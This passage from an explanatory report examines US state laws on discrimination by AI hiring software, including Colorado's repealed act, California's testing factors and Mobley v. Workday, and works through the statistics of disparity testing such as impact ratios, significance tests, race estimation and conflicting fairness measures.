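A deployer that complied with the rest of its duties, including a risk-management programme, an impact assessment and a yearly review for discrimination, earned a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general could overcome the presumption with evidence of carelessness, such as applicant records showing a pattern that any serious review would have caught. Since the state would normally have to prove carelessness anyway, the presumption probably added less protection than its name suggests. It also applied only in actions brought by the attorney general, so a rejected applicant who sued under Title VII would not have had to overcome it.

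The act gave a separate defence to companies that discovered and cured their own violations through user feedback, an internal review or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The company also had to be otherwise in compliance with a recognised risk-management framework. The act named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and accepted equivalents. Both named frameworks deal with how an organisation manages risk, and neither sets a maximum difference between groups. A company could follow both and still use software that screens out women, so the requirement to find and cure the violation was an important part of the defence.

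Other provisions gave companies reasons both to test and not to test. A company could run its system on applicants' data solely to check for discrimination, and that use would not itself count as discrimination. But if a developer's testing showed that a system in use had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, the developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. A developer that did no testing had to make such a report only if a deployer complained.

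Businesses objected that the duty was vague. The act did not specify which tests a reasonable company would run, how often, or how large a difference between groups was acceptable, so a company might learn what reasonable care required only when the attorney general sued. Defenders of the act could reply that courts have applied "reasonable" to new technologies for more than a century, that the word "unlawful" tied the duty to existing discrimination law, and that the list of steps showed companies how to earn the presumption. The attorney general could also write rules to fill in the details.

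That reply works well for tugs because a long series of cases has established what the standard requires. Under Colorado's act, cases would have come slowly because only the attorney general could enforce it, and courts had no settled practice of testing hiring software to consult. But a precise rule has a drawback too. If the act had named a single test and a pass mark, companies would have had little reason to look for anything else.

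### The suit, the standstill and the repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite stated "reservations", and it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session and again in a special session (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The special session did postpone the effective date to June 30, 2026.

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court to block the act. It made six constitutional claims, mostly under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the duty would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views. This argument fits a chatbot better than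 software that scores job applicants. Much of what a chatbot writes would have fallen outside the act, which covered only systems that made or substantially influenced consequential decisions.

The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The first argument resembles the one the Office of Legal Counsel made against federal disparate-impact rules that June. Its implications extend well beyond AI because Colorado's definition covered only impacts that were already unlawful. If the duty to prevent those impacts was unconstitutional,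 the older laws that prohibit them are open to the same objection.

The exemption was narrower than the department described. It covered using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, and it left other discrimination laws in place. But the department's objection had some basis, because a company that advertised jobs to only one race could have invoked the exemption under the Colorado act.

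Neither argument required a company to stop testing, because counting how many men and women the software forwards does not change anybody's score. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to throwing out results after people had taken the exam, but said that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. An employer that stops deducting points for something irrelevant before it scores the next applicants faces much less legal risk than one that rescores the previous applicants by sex.

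The legislature acted before the court ruled on the merits. On the afternoon the Justice Department moved to intervene, Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, agreed in a joint filing with xAI not to enforce the act. Cole reports in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved the agreement and the intervention within hours and suspended the deadlines in the case. Three weeks later, on May 14, Governor Polis signed the replacement, which removed the duty of care along with the risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Businesses and the governor had wanted changes for two years, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed.

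EPIC thought the repeal might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. According to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, xAI had 28 days from the repeal to amend its complaint to challenge the new act. The equal-protection argument applies to less of the new act. The new act confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, which would remain in force even if a court struck down the act.

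The federal government continues to put similar pressure on other states. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, sets out how the government will discourage, challenge and seek to override state AI laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the order created a task force to litigate against such laws, and that the administration released a framework for national legislation in March 2026. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling, and it obtained neither in Colorado's case. But Cooper, Weaver and colleagues think the intervention could encourage challenges to other states' laws (*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado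 AI Act*). Legislatures that have watched Colorado may also give way earlier.

### California's six factors

California's Civil Rights Council writes the rules under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state's main employment discrimination law. It had been studying hiring software since a hearing in April 2021, according to its *CRD Automated Decision Regulations Initial Statement* (2024). Its final rules, which are separate from the privacy rules on risk assessments, took effect on October 1, 2025. They cover even software that only helps a person decide, so they still apply if the employer's recruiter reads all 4,000 applications alongside the scores.

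The rules do not require testing, but they make anti-bias testing "or similar proactive efforts", or the lack of them, relevant to a discrimination claim and to any available defence. A court may consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the effort, its results, and the employer's response to them. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Employment discrimination using AI is still discrimination* (2025) concludes that a bias audit can help an employer.

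Suppose the employer's statistician tests the software in September 2027, six months after launch, using the records of 900 warehouse applicants. The software turns out to forward women less often than men. In June 2028 the vendor retrains its model. That October the software rejects a 58-year-old accountant, who sues for age discrimination. The September test would fare differently on each factor:

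- **Quality** concerns how well the statistician did the work. If a third of the applicants had left the question about sex blank and the statistician ignored them, the accountant's lawyer could attack the figures.
- **Efficacy** is less clear, because the rules do not define it. A court could ask whether the method was capable of finding the problem, or whether the whole effort reduced discrimination. Comparing totals would reveal a difference between men and women but would not identify the deduction for career gaps as its cause.
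- **Recency** hurts the employer. The test is 13 months old, and, worse, it examined a model that the employer no longer uses.
- **Scope** hurts it more. The statistician did not compare ages or look at accountants, so the test has almost nothing to contribute to this case. The accountant's lawyer might ask why the employer checked for one kind of discrimination and stopped.
- **Results** matter little to the accountant, but a woman rejected for a warehouse job could use them against the employer.
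- **Response** could rescue the employer in her case. If it had the deduction removed and repeated the test, it has a record of finding a problem and fixing it. If it filed the report and carried on, it has a record of knowing.

The rules give no order of importance and no passing score, and a good test is not a complete defence. If the software has a disparate impact, the employer must still justify the practice, and careful testing doesn't make an irrelevant deduction job-related. Testing is mainly useful for showing that there was no unlawful difference, that no better way of scoring was available, or that the employer did not intend to discriminate.

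Employers must also keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). An employer that never tests will therefore still have much of the data needed for a test, and a plaintiff's expert can ask for it. This may be why Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* describes the rules as an indirect requirement to audit. One lawyer quoted there doubted that employers could find enough credible outside auditors and advised them to ask vendors what testing they do. That is sensible, but a vendor's test on other companies' applicants would be weak on scope.

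### Illinois, New Jersey, Texas and Connecticut

Illinois came closest to a simple ban on discriminatory effects. HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act from January 1, 2026, forbids employers to use AI in hiring, promotion and similar decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. It also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class and requires them to give notice that they are using AI. The statute neither requires testing nor makes it a defence, so an employer's reason to test would be to find a violation before an applicant does.

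In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules apply to automated hiring tools. Once an applicant has shown a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. To do this, the employer needs evidence that a hiring tool's score predicts job performance. Comparing men's and women's scores does not provide that evidence. The rules matter more now that federal agencies are giving up disparate-impact enforcement.

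Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, by contrast forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. If the employer's software marks women down because of career gaps and nobody planned it, the employer could be liable in Illinois, would have to justify itself in New Jersey, and would not have violated the Texas act. The employer would still face some risk in Texas under federal law.

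The intent standard weakens the reason to test, because the results could be used against the employer. An employer that learns of the difference and keeps the deduction has not necessarily acted with intent, since knowing about an effect is different from wanting it, but a court could treat the decision to continue as evidence of intent. Texas offsets this with a defence, much like the one Colorado dropped, for companies that discover a violation through testing or internal review while substantially following NIST's framework.

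Starting October 1, 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. An employer therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the software made the choice, but this does not settle how much credit it should get for having checked the software.

Under Colorado's new act, a court divides fault between developer and deployer according to their responsibility, and contract clauses that protect a company from the consequences of its own discrimination are void, according to Taft. Suppose a court awards $500,000 and puts 60% of the fault on the developer. The deployer owes $200,000 for its 40% share and cannot use its contract to pass that on to the developer. The developer is not liable if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer never intended, documented or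 marketed. Each side therefore has a reason to keep records of what it tested and what it told the other.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

*Mobley v. Workday* is the case most likely to show how US courts handle evidence from testing. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that employers using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. More than 11,500 organisations use the software. Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the first dispute was over whether Mobley could sue it.

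In July 2024 the federal district court in northern California let the case proceed. The judge rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. But he accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated their traditional function of rejecting and advancing applicants to it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains the reasoning. In the running example, 3,400 of 4,000 applicants never reach the recruiter, so the employer has arguably delegated most of its rejections to the vendor.

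On May 16, 2025, the court conditionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to receive notice of a collective action under the federal age discrimination law and to join it. Mobley had met a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 applicants have joined.

On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the amended case against Workday to proceed. She allowed the claims under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Applicants in other states may therefore be able to use California law against a Californian vendor. She also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy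 for disability, but dismissed, on procedural grounds, a claim concerning Asian American applicants (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The employer in the running example, which has worried about how its deduction for gaps affects women, now also has to consider applicants who were out of work because they were ill.

The plaintiffs have asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that the plaintiffs have combined three features that two companies built on different data and that each customer switches on and configures for itself. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000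 people who joined the collective. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the two sides exchanged contained no ages.

Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. By itself, this proves little, because most applicants for most jobs get rejected or hear nothing. A test comparing rejection rates by age with and without the features would be much more informative, but it requires records that the plaintiffs have struggled to obtain.

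Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. More than three years into the case, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### Whether a test protects the company that runs it

In the same case, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held on May 29, 2026, that attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data that the plaintiffs had sought from Workday. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she relied on Workday's account that its lawyers had curated the data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had also restricted access to the people who needed the results for legal advice, according to a passage quoted by the law firm Houston Harbaugh.

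Workday publicly says that it tests rigorously to confirm that its tools "do not harm protected groups". The plaintiffs argued that the company had given up the privilege by mentioning its testing in a published fact sheet. The judge disagreed because Workday had said only that the tests existed, and had said so outside the litigation. Under this ruling, a vendor can advertise its testing and still withhold the results.

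Outsiders can conclude little from such an advertisement, as an earlier order shows. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the plaintiffs had asked for any data on people's sex, race or other group membership in the material Workday used to evaluate bias. Workday replied that none existed, and the judge accepted this. The reply does not contradict the claim to have tested, because a company can test without such data, for instance by guessing applicants' sex and race from their names. But applicants cannot find out which method Workday used or how well it worked.

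The plaintiffs could not get the applicants' records from Workday either. Its contracts give customers ownership of the data, and the judge found that Workday had no right to obtain it on demand, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026). Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge ordered Workday to hand over the reports on its own workforce that it files with federal agencies. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the reports are relevant to what it knew about differences between groups.

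Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put bias testing under the direction of lawyers. This is good advice for a single company facing a lawsuit, though one magistrate judge's order does not bind other courts. Privilege also has limits, so the advice suits some companies better than others. Privilege protects the test and the lawyers' advice, but the underlying facts, such as whom the software rejected, remain open to discovery. A company that wants credit under California's factors for the quality and results of its test will generally have to disclose the test, because it cannot rely on a favourable result in court and keep the rest secret.

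A company with good lawyers can test its software privately first, then commission a second test for publication if the result is good, or keep the report confidential and perhaps fix the software if it is bad. Courts and applicants then see mostly favourable tests. A published pass is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because outsiders don't know how many earlier tests failed.

Keeping a test report secret can also make problems harder to fix. Engineers need to know about a harmful deduction to remove it, but each engineer who sees the report for an ordinary business purpose weakens the argument that it exists for legal advice. The Colorado Privacy Act rules require a business to include its fairness results in a document that the attorney general can demand, so it would be hard for the business to claim, as an employer might, that only its lawyers needed the test. Colorado's repealed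 act addressed part of the problem by providing that a developer did not waive privilege when it gave documents to the attorney general.

An employer that found a problem and fixed it is in the best position in a California court, followed by one that never tested, and then by one that found a problem and did nothing. Not testing avoids a damaging report, but an opponent's expert can still find the differences in four years of records, and the harm grows with every batch of applicants. Testing is therefore usually worthwhile for an employer that is prepared to act on the result. An employer that already knows it will not change vendors or drop the deduction has an incentive not to test, which the California rules only partly remove by letting a court consider the lack of a test.

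Federal lending law has a privilege for self-testing that none of these states has copied for hiring. Since 1996 the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has let lenders keep certain voluntary tests for discrimination, such as sending trained testers to pose as borrowers, confidential if they take appropriate corrective action when they find a likely violation. The privilege does not cover analysis of a lender's existing loan files, so a version for hiring software would have to be broader to protect the statistician's work on applicant records. Such a law could keep an employer's report confidential if the employer fixed the problems it found, while letting rejected applicants obtain the report if it did not.

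## Measuring whether outcomes differ between groups

A disparity test compares how often members of different groups get a favourable outcome from the same decision. The calculation is simple, but the result depends on which decision the tester examines, whom they compare, how they express the difference and how large a difference counts as a disparity. A tester who makes these choices after looking at the records can often make them in a way that produces the result they want.

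The employer's statistician has the records of the 900 people who applied for warehouse jobs in the software's first six months. The employer had many warehouse vacancies in several states and set a lower cut-off for them than for its other jobs, so the software forwarded nearly half of the applicants. A third of them left the question about sex blank. Among the rest, the software forwarded 200 of 400 men and 84 of 200 women.

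### Choosing what to compare

The employer then hires 40 of those men and 20 of those women, or 10% of each group. A test of hiring would find no difference, because the recruiter took a larger share of the women who got through, but a test of forwarding would find one. Under the Uniform Guidelines (1978) issued by the EEOC and other agencies, federal enforcers usually look at this "bottom line" first and leave the separate steps alone if the whole process shows no adverse impact. But the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step, because the people rejected at that step still lost their chance. An assessor measuring the software's effect should therefore count the people it forwards.

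The comparison must also include the right people. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaska salmon cannery showed that nonwhite workers held most cannery jobs and white workers held most of the others. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the Supreme Court held that those percentages were not enough and required the workers to identify the particular practice that caused the imbalance. For the same reason, the employer's statistician compares people who applied for the same jobs and went through the same software, rather than using the sex ratio of the existing workforce, which would be little evidence of the software's effect.

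The guidelines ask employers to keep records by sex and by five racial and ethnic groups. They do not apply to age or disability, so a statistician examining a claim like Derek Mobley's against Workday has no official groups to compare. Federal law protects workers aged 40 and over, but software that favours 45-year-olds over 60-year-olds could pass a comparison that treats everyone in that age range as one group.

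The statistician next calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members whom the software forwards. It is 50% for men and 42% for women. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, 0.42 ÷ 0.50, or 0.84. New York City requires employers to publish ratios of this kind. The statistician could also report the difference of eight percentage points, which computer scientists call the demographic parity gap. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measure this gap in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

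The choice between a ratio and a difference matters most when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails. If the software forwarded 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio would be 0.92, which looks acceptable, but the software would be rejecting women five times as often as men. If it forwarded 2% of men and 1.5% of women, the ratio would be 0.75, which looks worrying, but the difference would affect only one woman in 200.

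### The four-fifths rule and the part played by chance

The usual threshold is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rate for men is 50%, so the threshold for women is 40%, or 80 of the 200. The software selected 84 women, so it passes.

A difference too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to apply these existing requirements to AI selection tools.

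Although the statistician has counted every applicant who stated their sex, the count is still uncertain as a guide to what the software does. Another six months would bring different applicants and a somewhat different ratio. A two-proportion test measures how easily such luck could produce the gap. It divides the gap by the amount of variation to expect if the software forwarded men and women at the same underlying rate, which is estimated here at 284 ÷ 600, or 47.3%:

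z = (0.50 − 0.42) ÷ √(0.473 × 0.527 × (1/400 + 1/200)) = 0.08 ÷ 0.0432 ≈ 1.85

Statisticians usually call a result significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a value that far from zero only 5% of the time. For a z of 1.85, the figure is about 6%, so the gap falls just short of significance.

A confidence interval gives more information. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(0.58/84 + 0.50/200), or about 0.097. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm and converting back to a ratio gives a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.02. The records are therefore compatible with software that forwards women about 30% less often than men, and with software that forwards them about 2% more often.

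The same calculations for a larger and a smaller employer give quite different results:

| Men forwarded | Women forwarded | Impact ratio | 95% interval | z | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 400 | 84 of 200 | 0.84 | 0.69 to 1.02 | 1.85 | Pass |
| 2,000 of 4,000 | 840 of 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.79 to 0.89 | 5.85 | Pass |
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.19 to 1.86 | 0.91 | Fail |

At the large employer, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 100 million tries, yet the software passes the four-fifths rule. At the small employer, the software fails the rule with almost no evidence of a real difference, and forwarding one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.8, enough to pass. The ratio measures how large a difference is and the significance test measures how easily chance could explain it, so neither can replace the other.

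Courts have used both the four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance. According to an article in the National Law Review, they approve of the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb but warn against applying it mechanically. Some look instead for a gap of two or more standard deviations, roughly a z of 2. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about a drug test for police officers, nearly every officer of each race passed, so the impact ratio was close to 1. But Black officers failed several times as often, and the difference was statistically significant. The federal appeals court held that a statistically significant difference was enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim and that the officers did not also have to show a practically important one.

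At very large employers, a significance test can detect differences too small for anyone to care about. If software forwarded 50% of 40,000 men and 49% of 20,000 women, z would be about 2.3. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group. That complaint is a reason to consider the size of the difference as well, but not to ignore a 16% shortfall that luck cannot explain.

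An employer can also exploit the test's dependence on the number of applicants by splitting them into smaller groups. At the same selection rates, about 75 more applicants would have made the warehouse result significant. If the statistician had run four separate tests on 150 applicants each, z would have been about 0.9 in each test, and the employer could have filed four reports of "no significant difference".

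The official threshold may soon disappear. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC scheduled its withdrawal of the guidelines for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed its references to them effective July 31. Statisticians can calculate the ratio without a regulation, but they need data, and the EEOC has also proposed to end the requirement that employers keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity. Ending that requirement could do more to prevent disparity tests than losing the 80% threshold.

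### People the totals leave out

Applicants who leave the question about sex blank can overturn the warehouse result. Suppose half of the 300 applicants who did not state their sex were women, and the software forwarded 135 of the 300. The impact ratio for all 900 applicants would be 0.70 if those forwarded were 90 men and 45 women, but 0.96 if they were 60 men and 75 women. The employer's records are consistent with both, so a report that gives only 0.84 is more precise than the evidence allows.

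A comparison of men with women can also hide a problem that affects only some women. Suppose the 600 applicants who stated their sex are all either Black or white:

| Group | Forwarded | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 125 of 250 | 50% |
| Black men | 75 of 150 | 50% |
| White women | 60 of 120 | 50% |
| Black women | 24 of 80 | 30% |

The ratio by sex is still 0.84. The ratio by race is 0.86, because the software forwarded 43% of Black applicants and 50% of white ones. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, but the software forwards Black women at 0.6 times the rate of everyone else, and the difference has a z-score of 3.3.

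Combining sex with race makes each group smaller and increases the number of comparisons. Dividing the guidelines' five racial and ethnic groups by sex makes ten groups, nine of which are compared with the group that has the highest rate. If the comparisons were independent, fair software would have a 37% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. A common remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by nine, which requires stronger evidence from each comparison. The result for Black women would still be significant, but a real difference in a group of 15 people almost certainly would not. A report should therefore state which groups were too small to test and should not count them as passes.

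Selection rates leave out people who never applied. Suppose the application page had not warned that the employer wants an unbroken work history, and 100 more women with gaps had applied. If the software had forwarded ten of them, the women's selection rate would have been 94 of 300, or 31%, and the impact ratio 0.63. The warning raises the ratio by driving away women whom the software would mostly have rejected. Outreach can lower the ratio, because an employer that persuades less experienced women to apply may see their selection rate fall even though it has excluded nobody. To detect either effect, the statistician has to compare the applicants with the people in the area who could do the job. The EEOC guidelines let agencies infer adverse impact if an employer kept no data and employs fewer members of a group than would be expected from the labour market.

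Small employers might get a large enough sample by pooling their records. The guidelines allow evidence from another employer if it used the procedure in the same manner and in similar circumstances. The second condition is very important because pooling can create a difference between groups that exists at neither employer. Suppose one employer forwards 60% of all applicants (180 of 300 men and 30 of 50 women), while another forwards 20% (20 of 100 men and 30 of 150 women). Together they forward 50% of men and 30% of women, an impact ratio of 0.6, because a larger share of the women applied to the stricter employer. Pooling can also hide a difference that exists at both employers.

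The statistician can avoid this by comparing men and women within each employer and combining the results. If each employer forwarded women at its overall rate, the first would forward 30 of its 50 women and the second 30 of its 150. The expected total is 60, which matches the number of women actually forwarded. A vendor that publishes one ratio for all of its customers has usually not made this adjustment, and the ratio is hard to interpret if each customer configures the product for itself, as Workday says its customers do.

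### Estimating race from names and addresses

Many organisations have no record of race for the people they assess. Most US lenders may not ask borrowers for it, and job applicants often decline to answer. Statisticians then estimate it, most often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census figures on the race of people who share the applicant's surname, and then adjusts them for where the applicant lives:

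P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to three in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. The weights are then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for Black and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.5 / 2, or 75%. A variant, BIFSG, also uses first names. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent among people of the same race, which is not true when families settle near relatives.

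Estimates of race are wrong for many individuals, and the errors can bias a disparity test either way. If the software forwards 35% of 500 Black applicants and 50% of 500 white applicants, the true impact ratio is 0.70. Suppose the statistician labels each person with the more likely race, and a random fifth of each group gets the wrong label. Each labelled group then contains 400 people of the labelled race and 100 of the other. The measured selection rates become 38% and 47%, and the ratio rises to 0.81, which passes the 0.80 threshold that the true ratio fails.

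Errors that depend on an applicant's address can instead exaggerate the gap. Suppose BISG mislabels as white the 100 Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods. The software forwards half of them, perhaps because it gives credit for their short commutes, but only 30% of the other 400 Black applicants. The true ratio is 0.68, but the measured ratio is 0.60.

Analysts can count each person fractionally, for example as 75% Black and 25% white, instead of assigning them a single race. This works if race makes no further difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and neighbourhood, but analysts testing for discrimination cannot assume that. If five Black and five white neighbours share a surname and the software forwards only the white ones, analysts counting fractionally would record 2.5 successes for each group and find no difference. A sensible check is to ask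 a random sample of applicants for their race, measure how errors in the estimates relate to outcomes, and widen the reported range accordingly.

### Colorado's insurance rules

Colorado's insurance regulators have come closer than any other state authority to prescribing a statistical test. The state's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through algorithms or external consumer data, such as information from data brokers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the definition, a worse outcome for a protected group is unfair only if it also exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs. An insurer may therefore charge one group more to the extent that the group's claims justify it. This exception resembles the business-necessity defence in employment law.

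In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft test for life insurers, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. It would have required insurers to estimate applicants' race and ethnicity using BIFSG, then test approval decisions and premiums for differences from white applicants. If a difference was statistically significant and was at least five percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in premiums, the insurer would have had to test its individual variables to find out which of them contributed.

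The draft considered both the size of a gap, as the four-fifths rule does, and its statistical significance. It required further testing only if the difference in approval rates was significant and reached five percentage points. A gap of 50% to 42% among 600 applicants would not have triggered further testing, because it isn't significant. The same gap among 6,000 applicants would have, although it passes the four-fifths rule. A significant gap of one point would have been too small. An employer could use the same method, though five points would be a poor threshold for software that forwards only 2% of applicants.

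Colorado has never adopted the test. Its general rules on how insurers govern their models, Regulation 10-1-1, have covered life insurers since November 2023, according to the actuarial firm Milliman. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the state extended the rules to car and health insurers from October 15, 2025. The rules require a yearly report describing the insurer's quantitative testing, but a bulletin reissued on June 10, 2026, waives that description for all three kinds of insurer until the state adopts testing standards, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

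The Casualty Actuarial Society nonetheless describes the amended regulation as requiring tests for racial discrimination, with detailed guidance still to come. That is compatible with the waiver, which covers only the report and leaves the rest of the regulation in force. But more than five years after the statute, the most specific test any state has drafted is not binding. For now, insurers have no prescribed method or threshold to meet, and they do not have to tell the state what they found.

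### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Selection rates do not measure how well applicants would have done the job. An employer might prefer to check whether the software makes mistakes equally often for men and women (equal error rates), or whether a given score implies the same chance of success for both (equal calibration). When the share of suitable applicants (the base rate) differs between the groups, the software can generally meet only one of three criteria: equal selection rates, equal error rates or equal calibration.

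Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to drive forklifts. Local training courses have recruited mostly men, so 60 of the men and 30 of the women would do the job well. For men, the software forwards 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones, which makes 48 + 8, or 56 people. The table shows three ways of treating the women:

| Rule for the women | Women forwarded | Suitable share of those forwarded: men, women | Unsuitable applicants forwarded: men, women |
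|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as men | 24 suitable and 14 unsuitable, 38 in all | 86%, 63% | 20%, 20% |
| Same suitable share as men | 24 suitable and 4 unsuitable, 28 in all | 86%, 86% | 20%, 6% |
| Same selection rate as men | 56, at most 30 of them suitable | 86%, at most 54% | 20%, at least 37% |

If the software has the same error rates for men and women, the impact ratio is 38 ÷ 56, or 0.68. A recruiter who notices that a smaller share of the forwarded women succeed may start to discount them. Forwarding groups of men and women with the same share of suitable candidates removes that problem, but it lowers the ratio to 0.5 and makes unsuitable men more than three times as likely as unsuitable women to be forwarded. It also only partly achieves calibration, which would require rejected men and women to be equally likely to succeed as well. Equal selection rates would require the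 software to forward many more unsuitable women.

Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Let p be the share of a group that is suitable, t the share of suitable applicants whom the software forwards, f the share of unsuitable applicants whom it forwards, and v the suitable share of everyone forwarded. By definition, v = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f), which rearranges to:

f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

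If t and v are the same for both groups and p differs, f must differ too. Apart from trivial cases, such as forwarding nobody, the only exception is software that never forwards an unsuitable applicant. Even software that made no mistakes would forward 60 men and 30 women, so the selection rates would still differ.

US employment law first compares selection rates between groups, then lets the employer justify a difference. This is practical because an employer can count the people it selected but can't see how those it rejected would have performed. The most direct way to equalise the rates would be to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes, but Title VII forbids this. An employer that wants more equal rates has to change the scoring for everyone or change who applies.

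### What the difference leaves open

The software may have forwarded fewer women because of the deduction for gaps in work history, one of the twelve screening questions, or a shortage of women with warehouse experience, and the warehouse figures alone don't show which. The statistician can have the vendor rescore the same 600 applications with the deduction switched off and everything else unchanged. If the software then forwards 190 men and 94 women, the deduction accounts for nearly all of the gap, because the selection rates become 47.5% and 47%. The Office of Legal Counsel wants plaintiffs to show, from the first pleading, that the practice and not some outside factor caused the disparity. Women's career breaks have outside causes, but the vendor and the employer chose to deduct points for them, and rescoring isolates the effect of that choice.

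The figures also do not show whether the score is related to the job. A test that accurately identifies who can lift heavy boxes may forward half as many women as men and still be lawful. Choosing applicants by lottery would produce an impact ratio close to 1 but would not predict who can do the job.

The 0.84 also doesn't show whether the employer has what lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative, an equally effective practice with less impact, so someone has to look for one.

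### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A search for an alternative with less impact starts with a measure of what the employer needs, such as how well scores predict supervisors' ratings after a year. The vendor then produces several versions of the software, records the accuracy and impact ratio of each, and discards any version that another beats on both measures. The remaining versions form a Pareto frontier, along which the employer can raise the impact ratio only by giving up some accuracy. If the current software lies behind the frontier, there is an alternative that is at least as accurate and has a higher impact ratio.

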